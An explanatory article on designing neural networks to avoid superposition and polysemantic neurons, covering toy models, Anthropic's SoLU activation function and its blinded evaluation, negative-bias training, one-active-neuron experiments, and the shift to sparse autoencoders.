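# Designing neural networks to avoid superposition and polysemantic neurons

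## Why try to build networks whose neurons each have one meaning?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training rather than from instructions written by a person. Each layer of the network is made up of neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained network's numbers what it computes and how. This would be much easier if each neuron had one meaning, but in language models many neurons have several. Since 2022 researchers, first at the AI company Anthropic, have tried to prevent this by changing how they build or train a network, instead of separating the meanings afterwards. Anthropic gave up the approach in 2023, and other groups have since revived it with new designs.

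A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in German". A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described both kinds in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and one responds to dog heads facing either way. Another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these things share a shape that people overlook, the researchers generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, cats' eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

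Polysemantic neurons seem to be more common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

### Why polysemantic neurons block reverse engineering

Present-day language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to each of many neurons. Anthropic's researchers had already reverse-engineered small attention-only transformers by rewriting each one as an equivalent network with no intermediate activations left to explain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point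 out in *Softmax Linear Units* that the nonlinearity of an MLP layer makes this method impossible, so understanding a full transformer requires knowing what its neurons represent. They compare the network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, since a reader can't understand the code without knowing what the variables mean.

Polysemantic neurons make individual weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues write that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can examine separately.

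Safety is another motive. Researchers would like to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. A complete list of the model's features would be a large step towards that. If every feature had its own neuron, they could get the list by going through the neurons.

### Two opposing pressures

The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. On the usual account, a feature is a direction in that space, and it need not be the direction of any one neuron. If only linear operations surround a layer, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get exactly the same outputs, so no neuron's direction is special in such a layer.

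An MLP layer is different because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The ReLU, the simplest common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It can act on a feature without affecting others if that feature lies along a single neuron, but if the feature lies at an angle, the ReLU acts on a mixture of features. This creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons, though stronger pressures can outweigh it.

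The stronger cause of polysemantic neurons, if the usual hypothesis is right, is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active as well.

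A small example shows why superposition can cause little interference. A network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving each an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. It can then read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU.

- **One feature active, with value 1.** It reads as 1. Each of the other two reads as the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5, and the ReLU sets that to zero. The readout is perfect.
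- **Two active together.** Each gets 1 from itself and −0.5 from the other, so each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The third comes to −1, and the ReLU sets it to zero.
- **All three active.** The arrows cancel and everything reads as zero.

Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Exactly two are active together with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.03%, and all three are active together on one input in a million. The average squared error is roughly 0.00015. Without overlap, two features get a dimension each and the third is dropped. The error is then 1 whenever the third feature is active, or 0.01 on average, about 65 times worse.

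The result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the two readings of −0.5 count as errors whenever a single feature is active, which raises the triangle's average error to about 0.015 and makes dropping a feature the better choice. The result also depends on the features being rare. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, and the triangle's average error (0.56) is again higher than the error from dropping a feature (0.5).

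If the two dimensions are two neurons, each neuron helps represent at least two features, no matter how the triangle is rotated.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the same Anthropic group trained tiny networks on artificial features and found that training does produce arrangements like this one. A network with two dimensions, given five features of unequal importance, stored only the two most important when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

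Those networks only stored features and read them back. In a further experiment, 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active on 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature because of the incentive towards alignment. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

Features in real text tend to fall towards the rare end of that range. Even a feature as broad as a writing system can be rare. Arabic script made up 0.13% of tokens in the training data that Bricken and colleagues used. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about modestly famous people, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

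*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives the general reason why rarity matters. If any feature can occur together with any other, a layer has to keep every combination distinct, so *m* on/off neurons can represent only *m* features. If features never occur together, most of those combinations don't arise, and the layer can use their activation patterns to represent other things. Four on/off neurons can then distinguish sixteen coloured shapes, as long as only one shape appears at a time.

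### An observation and one proposed cause

Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, which researchers observe by looking at what the neurons respond to, though people often confuse the two terms. The hypothesis fits much of what researchers see. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in the later layers, where features are more specific and so rarer. In transformers, the first MLP layer is extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer has to distinguish cases like "die" in English and "die" in German, and features that specific would be very rare.

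A layer that holds more features than it has dimensions must have polysemantic neurons, but finding such neurons does not prove that a layer holds that many features. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that for large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

Neurons can become polysemantic in at least two other ways. One is rotation, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two neurons represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to both neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't overlap, and a plain linear readout recovers both exactly. Another way seems to be chance during training. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers in which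 polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

Some neurons that researchers count as polysemantic may not respond to unrelated features. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked at neurons that respond to both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside. Across nine language models, two sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more of the same neurons than two sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words, so many of these neurons respond to the word form. The effect on the overall count looks modest so far. After correcting for it in the small model GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons that the standard score had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic, which Ait Hou and Hwa consider a lower bound.

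The distinction matters for network design because a design could remove superposition completely and still have polysemantic neurons. Anthropic abandoned the approach in 2023 for this reason.

### Three strategies

In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers can build models that don't have it, or they can find the directions that represent features in a trained model. They can also combine the two approaches by changing the model so that it has less superposition, or a kind that is easier to decode, and then decoding what is left.

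The usual tool for decomposing a trained model is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sparse sum of many learned features. Researchers train it on those activations to minimise the squared difference between the original and rewritten activations, plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations that pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the size of the autoencoder. One feature responds to Arabic script. No single neuron matches this feature, and the one whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

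Decomposing a finished model has the great advantage of not affecting its performance, but in 2022 building the model differently looked cleaner. With one feature per neuron, the number of features is the number of neurons, whereas nobody knows in advance how many features to look for in a finished model. The features would also be the parts the network computes with, rather than a separate description of it. Decomposing a large model also looked like a huge engineering problem. Elhage and colleagues imagined having to expand a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens, perhaps a thousandfold. Finally, interference raises a network's error during training and so discourages superposition, but any superposition left in a finished model stays there.

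They also had some grounds for thinking it possible. In the toy networks, superposition switched on and off at sharp thresholds, which suggested that a network might have a regime with none at all. Penalizing the total size of the hidden activations was enough to reach that regime in the toy networks, though it raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

If superposition lets a layer of *n* neurons act like a much larger layer, then removing it is like shrinking the model, and the rarer the features, the more the model shrinks. Bricken and colleagues recall that the team at first thought the approach possible but expected "a large performance hit". They still considered it worth pursuing. A model with known features, even one too weak for practical use, would let researchers check their methods, since nobody knows the true features of ordinary models.

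Elhage and colleagues also saw a possible way to avoid this loss. The estimate of a large loss assumes a fixed number of neurons, but developers pay for computation. In a mixture of experts, a layer consists of many small networks (experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token, so the idle ones use almost no computation. If only active neurons used any computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into a separate neuron for each feature without using more, and superposition would lose most of its advantage. They were unsure how close real hardware could come to this extreme. The same paper names less demanding changes that seemed promising, including a different activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. Anthropic had already tried changing the activation function in real language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022).

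## Did changing the activation function make neurons easier to interpret?

Anthropic's new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), made more neurons look interpretable with almost no loss in performance. In most of the models Anthropic tested, people could quickly explain about 60% of neurons with SoLU and about 35% without it. However, the version that performs well includes an extra step that probably reintroduces superposition in a form the test could not detect.

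### How SoLU works

Many language models at the time used an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues give a close approximation:

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, so GeLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost 0. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input.

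SoLU swaps the sigmoid for a softmax, which takes the inputs of all the neurons in a layer and turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where neuron *i*'s share is exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Each neuron outputs its input times its share. Because the shares come from exponentials, a neuron whose input is 3 higher than another's gets a share 20 times as large. With four neurons, the two functions give these outputs:

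| Inputs | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

With inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values reduce the small ones almost to zero. SoLU also shrinks inputs spread across many neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU keeps 95% of the first one's length and only 25% of the second's.

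Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* why SoLU should push features onto their own neurons. When several features share a neuron, its activation alone doesn't show which of them is present, so later layers have to combine it with the activations of other neurons. SoLU suppresses those other neurons whenever one neuron is strongly active (an effect called lateral inhibition), which makes sharing less useful, while a feature with its own neuron loses almost nothing.

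### The cost and the repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. Suppressing superposition would be expected to cause this kind of loss.

The researchers then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. A LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each activation by one learned number and adds another. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models performed about as well as GeLU models.

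There is good evidence that SoLU models perform about as well as GeLU models. The researchers trained matching models of both kinds, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To make small differences visible, they calculated how large a GeLU model would have to be to reach each SoLU model's loss. That size was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the SoLU model's size, and was 1.01 times for the largest model. On seven sets of test questions, SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend. They took less than 1% longer to train. The researchers used their GeLU settings without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate how well SoLU can do.

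They considered equal performance essential. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that adopted a weaker design would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model.

A later experiment suggests that models with equal scores may still differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trainable linear layer. Wherever they made the join, the loss was higher when early SoLU layers fed into later GeLU layers than when early GeLU layers fed into later SoLU layers. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of a model's hidden layers. But SoLU models were also easier to join to themselves than GeLU models were, so some of the asymmetry might arise because later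 SoLU layers are easier to connect to. The models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters.

### Why the repair undermines the aim

LayerNorm can restore what SoLU suppresses, because it ignores the overall scale of its input. Take two inputs with the same pattern but different strengths:

- SoLU(1, 1, 0, 0) ≈ (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)
- SoLU(4, 4, 0, 0) ≈ (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)

After SoLU, the weaker pattern is less than a fifth the size of the stronger one. LayerNorm, ignoring its learned adjustments, turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). In the weaker case, the mean is about 0.18 and every activation differs from it by about 0.18. The standard deviation is therefore also about 0.18, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1 or −1. SoLU can therefore make a feature that lies across two neurons tiny, and LayerNorm can then restore it to full size.

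The same point follows from the formula. Every neuron's share has the same denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), and LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

So the denominator, which makes each neuron's share depend on the other neurons, has no effect on what the rest of the network receives. It only changes the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers tried to interpret.

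Some competition remains because one very large activation raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides all the others. Suppose the first of four neurons represents only one feature, while the third and fourth together represent a second feature.

- **Only the second feature is active.** Inputs of (0, 0, 1, 1) come out of SoLU and LayerNorm as (−1, −1, 1, 1). The feature's two neurons stand 2 above the idle second neuron.
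- **Both are active.** Inputs of (4, 0, 1, 1) come out as (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57). The gap shrinks to 0.03, and the second feature has almost disappeared.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that trained SoLU models contain two tiers of features like these. Features with their own neurons would dominate whenever they are active, and the others would have a large effect only when none of those features is active. The researchers describe this as superposition being "smuggled through" in small activations.

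They also count these results as evidence that superposition is real, since performance fell when SoLU made superposition difficult and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. They call this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, because LayerNorm may also have helped as they first intended, by making training easier, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### The blinded test

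To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, the researchers drew 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and 60 from each model's GeLU counterpart. They added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Three authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

For each neuron, an evaluator spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated it, with the active tokens highlighted in shades of red. The evaluator marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

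In the models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators marked about 35% of GeLU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. With 240 neurons in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 64-layer result is much less clear. The share of interpretable neurons rose from 33% (20 of 60) to 42% (25 of 60). If the two models had equal shares, samples of this size would still differ by five or more neurons over a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 26, so the data are consistent with no gain and, barely, with the 25-point gain of the smaller models. The researchers would have needed more than 500 neurons from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points.

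The interpretable share of SoLU neurons fell from 60% in the smaller models to 42% in the largest, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes. If so, GeLU neurons should also become harder to interpret, but their interpretable share stayed at about a third. The researchers' other explanation is that something about very deep models weakens SoLU's effect, which would be a more serious problem for the approach.

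The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the GeLU and SoLU models, 12 or 13 points from each. The extra LayerNorm might therefore account for half of the gain, but with 60 neurons, differences of that size could also be due to chance.

### What the test could not see

The evaluators judged neurons by their strongest activations. SoLU preserves large activations and shrinks small ones, so it could make a neuron's strongest activations fit a single theme while other features remain in its weak ones. Evaluators would then judge the neuron interpretable even though it was still polysemantic.

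To investigate this, the researchers collected text that activated neurons at many different levels, before and after the LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated things after the LayerNorm, especially when they were only slightly active. One neuron responded to "left" and "right", mostly when they described body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern, and among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after the LayerNorm. He did this informally and without blinding, so bias could have affected the result, but the researchers found the effect so striking that they believe it is real.

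At a 2023 hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues made a small attempt to find hidden features in another way, using a one-layer SoLU model. In one experiment in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, they took the activations that were smallest before the LayerNorm, removed them after it, and looked for a cluster whose removal raised the loss unusually much, but found none. This is weak evidence against hidden features, because a feature spread across many neurons would give each of them only a small effect. The researchers also warn that they worked quickly and may have made errors.

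Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for designs that aim to give strong activations a single meaning. They now think that looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly is "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments".

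The strictest evaluator's ratings in the original results don't settle this worry. This evaluator was less willing than the other two to ignore weak activations, and found a larger gain from SoLU (from about 20% to 60%, compared with 40% to 60% for the others). But the evaluators saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where SoLU has already shrunk the weak ones. That alone would tend to make a strict evaluator prefer SoLU neurons.

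Other ways of scoring neurons can give very different figures. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that these explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 35%, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did and GPT-2 is a different model. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many neurons that look simple in their top examples are not simple overall. The OpenAI researchers also found that training models with different activation functions raised their explanation scores, which is some separate evidence that the choice of function matters.

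### Was it still a net gain?

Elhage and colleagues thought so, mainly because they could easily understand many neurons in the early MLP layers of SoLU models. They had made almost no progress with those layers in ordinary models, despite a lot of effort.

Neurons in the early layers often join tokens into words. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing", and three others each respond to the word "die" in one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). Neurons in the middle layers tend to represent more abstract things, such as numbers used to count people. Neurons in the late layers often turn words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely next, as in "st|rag|glers".

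The researchers based most of these interpretations on a fairly quick look, but in a one-layer model they could check them without relying on the examples that activated each neuron most. Each neuron in such a model affects the output directly, so they could tell from its weights which tokens it makes more or less likely. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and other characters. Its weights made tokens typical of such strings more likely and common English words less likely, as expected if the interpretation was right.

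So SoLU was probably useful for exploring a model. Other researchers also studied SoLU models. For example, *Neuron to Graph* (2023) presents an algorithm for interpreting neurons automatically and tests it on a SoLU model.

The case for SoLU is much weaker for safety, which requires a complete list of features. SoLU may make the missing features harder to find than they are in an ordinary model, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that many of them are essential to the model's performance. They also warn that a researcher who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could wrongly believe they had understood everything. Without an estimate of how many features are hidden, nobody can say whether SoLU made the model as a whole easier or harder to understand.

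Later assessments have been lukewarm. Nanda guesses that SoLU is an improvement "but not that significant a one", and that substantial superposition remains. In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023), a list of open research problems, he calls the SoLU paper's measures of polysemanticity "somewhat limited" and invites others to find better ones. Barez and colleagues say SoLU's main limitation is that the LayerNorm displaces superposition. Nanda still regards SoLU as a proof of concept because it showed that two models can perform equally well even when one has many more neurons that people can make some sense of. He thinks there may be better designs.

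## Why did Anthropic conclude that architecture was not enough?

Anthropic's researchers trained language models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but the models still had polysemantic neurons. The researchers also found a reason to expect polysemantic neurons in any model trained to predict text. Less than a year earlier, toy experiments had suggested that neurons might be made monosemantic without hurting performance.

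### The hopeful result

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on a task whose true features the researchers knew. Each input began as a list of 512 features, each of which had a 1 in 64 chance of taking a random value between 0 and 1 and was otherwise zero, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 numbers into 64, and the network was trained to recover the original 512 using a squared-error loss. The network usually had 1,024 ReLU neurons, or two for every feature.

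The researchers scored each neuron by switching on each feature alone at full strength, then dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. A neuron that responds equally to only two features scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single feature scores 1. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. Unlike the blinded test of SoLU, this strict test counts weak responses against a neuron.

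Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the training steps) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

Training doesn't reliably find monosemantic solutions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes toy networks that were wide enough to reach zero loss but learned polysemantic solutions anyway.

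### Steering training with a negative bias

Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a learned constant that a neuron adds to its input before applying the ReLU. With a bias of −0.4, a neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds 0.4.

This filters out interference. In 64 dimensions, 512 random directions overlap, and when eight features are active, the false reading for an absent feature typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. A small reading is therefore probably interference, while a large one probably means the feature is present. In one trained network, the monosemantic neurons output nothing until their feature's strength passed about 0.4. When features were a quarter as common, there was less interference and the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

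The researchers used this to steer training by starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active, so the network could not learn. They applied weight decay to the biases, which slowly pulled them towards zero until some neurons became active and the network could train normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the finished network minimised only the task loss. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

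The more standard way to encourage activation sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds the total size of the activations to the loss. The best network trained with one was about as monosemantic as with a negative starting bias, and did no better on the task. An L1 penalty hurts performance if it is too strong, because it changes which solution has the lowest loss. A negative starting bias only changes which solution training reaches, but the decay rate needs tuning for each task.

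Jermyn and colleagues found that 65 polysemantic neurons remained in the standard setting, all with positive biases. Together, these neurons add between 9% and 16% of each feature's strength to the output. This helps because even a faint reading has some chance of being real, so the best estimate of a feature is slightly above zero. The positive biases mostly keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so they act almost as a linear map. A linear map from 64 inputs can carry at most 64 independent directions, so many more such neurons would add nothing. With 32 inputs there were 33 of these neurons, and with 128 there were 130. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why the number slightly exceeds the number of inputs.

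### The limits of the toy result

The method worked best when neurons outnumbered features. Networks with a negative starting bias had slightly lower loss than the others above 512 neurons, but slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. Language models probably have many more features than neurons, and adding neurons requires more computation. The researchers tried to reduce the computation by leaving out connections at random, but leaving out even a modest share raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation.

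On a harder task, where the network had to output the absolute values of the features, a negative starting bias was not enough. The researchers also needed a high learning rate or slower decay. They think the network took longer to learn this task, so the biases decayed too far before it could reach the monosemantic solution. Very rare features cause the same problem because they seldom appear in training, and many features in language are far rarer than 1 in 64. Slower decay helps but makes training longer.

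The effect disappeared when features were common. The share of monosemantic neurons began to fall when about 16 features were active at once. At 128, twice the number of inputs, almost none were left. The method also worked with GeLU, but networks with SoLU behaved so differently that the researchers stopped testing them.

Bricken and colleagues later described a more basic limit. Experiments on more realistic tasks suggested that solutions with equal loss were specific to the toy task.

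### One active neuron with several meanings

Brian Chen of Anthropic trained language models with increasing pressure to activate fewer neurons at once, ending with models in which only one neuron was active at a time. Superposition represents features as different but overlapping combinations of neurons, so it could not occur in these final models, yet their neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues announced this result in October 2023, and Chen and Chris Olah gave examples in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes.

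In a one-layer model with very sparse activations, for example, one neuron responded to "it's", to "and/" and to "many of" or "some of", and no other neuron was active to show which was present. The model still made sensible predictions for each case because it got the missing information from the residual stream, the list of numbers kept for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Chen and Olah regard this as worse than ordinary superposition, because researchers can no longer understand the MLP layer separately from the rest of the model.

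Anthropic then removed the residual stream as a source of information by replacing it with the MLP layer's output, which severely damaged performance. Even when only one neuron was active, it could have two meanings. For example, one neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns, when the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy", when the model predicted "acy".

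A single number can carry several meanings in this way because the output layer can respond differently to different strengths. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C. If its output is *x*, the next layer can give the three matching tokens the scores *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8:

| Neuron's output | Score for A's token | Score for B's token | Score for C's token |
|---|---|---|---|
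| 1 (feature A) | **1** | 0 | −3 |
| 2 (feature B) | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| 3 (feature C) | 3 | 6 | **7** |

The correct token always has the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of it.

### Why the usual loss favours shared neurons

Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a small example. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and never occur together, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token.

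- **The neuron fires only on A.** When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty, and the loss is zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, the model gives each remaining token a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- **The neuron fires on A and B.** Whether or not it fires, two tokens remain possible, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. The loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69.

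The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss than a monosemantic one, just as in twenty questions it is better to ask a question that halves the possibilities than to guess one answer at a time.

The even split has no advantage under squared error. If the neuron fires only on A, the error is zero a quarter of the time and (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. If it fires on A and B, the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5.

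The tie holds for any number *n* of equally likely features. When *k* features share a state of the neuron (on or off), the error in that state is 1 − 1/*k*. The state occurs *k*/*n* of the time, so it contributes (*k* − 1)/*n* to the average error. The two states together contain all *n* features, so the average error is (*n* − 2)/*n* no matter how the features are divided between them.

When some features are more common than others, squared error can favour the monosemantic neuron while cross-entropy still favours the polysemantic one. The difference under cross-entropy can also become very large when there are many features. The table compares three cases, with at most one neuron active at a time:

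| Features | What the neurons fire on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, equally likely; 1 neuron | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4, with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%; 1 neuron | A (40%) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| | A and D (40% and 10%) | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 1,000, equally likely; 99 neurons | one feature each | 6.13 | 0.90 |
| | ten features each | 2.30 | 0.90 |

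Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy models with squared error, whereas developers normally train language models with cross-entropy, which is one reason the toy result may not carry over. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce "fully monosemantic language models".

### How strong is the argument?

The four-feature example proves that a model without superposition can still do better with a polysemantic neuron. The example uses a simplified on/off neuron, but letting features share a neuron helps even more when the neuron has graded outputs, as the "diplomacy" neuron shows.

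However, the example depends on neurons being scarce. With three neurons for the four features, A, B and C could each have their own, and the absence of any active neuron would indicate D. The loss would then be zero under either measure. The toy networks had two neurons per feature, so their success may be due as much to having plenty of neurons as to squared error.

Allowing only one active neuron also severely limits how many cases a layer can distinguish. If the neurons are on/off, a layer of 512 can distinguish only 512 cases, but if ten can be active at once, there are more than 10^20 possible combinations. Training therefore put unusually strong pressure on Chen's strictest models to use the same neuron for several features. Their results show that extreme activation sparsity doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, but they are weaker evidence about moderate sparsity in a layer with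 many more neurons.

A penalty on activity can also make the monosemantic neuron the better choice. In the four-feature example, a neuron that fires only on A is active half as often as the polysemantic one. It therefore has the lower total loss if each firing adds between about 0.53 and 2.24, although the model predicts less well. The penalty makes no difference if exactly one on/off neuron must be active on every input, because the total activity is then the same however the neurons divide the features.

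The experimental evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic's notes describe a few individual neurons but give no figures for how many were polysemantic or how much each level of sparsity reduced performance. By comparison, the SoLU paper reported blinded ratings of 660 neurons. The detailed examples in the notes come from one-layer models, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

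Anthropic therefore has a strong case that removing superposition is not enough to make every neuron monosemantic. This does not rule out designs that make more neurons monosemantic, and Chen and Olah say only that the counterexample led the team to "deprioritize" sparse activations. But a partial gain is less useful to anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features, especially if the remaining features move into the residual stream or into different activation levels of one neuron.

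Other researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. It treats the question as unsettled.

### Why sparse autoencoders took over

By the spring of 2023, Anthropic was already working on the alternative, dictionary learning. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) included a note on using it to address superposition. Sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, learn by minimising squared error, so the cross-entropy argument doesn't apply to their features, even though the language model learned with cross-entropy.

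The results were also much better than anything the team had obtained from neurons. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, an annotator scored neurons and autoencoder features for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, to avoid the weakness of the SoLU test. The median score was 0 for neurons, which meant that the annotator couldn't guess at a meaning, and 12 for features. The only annotator was one of the paper's authors, but features also did better in tests where the language model Claude explained both.

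The features did not capture everything the layer does. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, 4,096 features kept 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that such percentages may mislead, because each further gain probably requires many more features.

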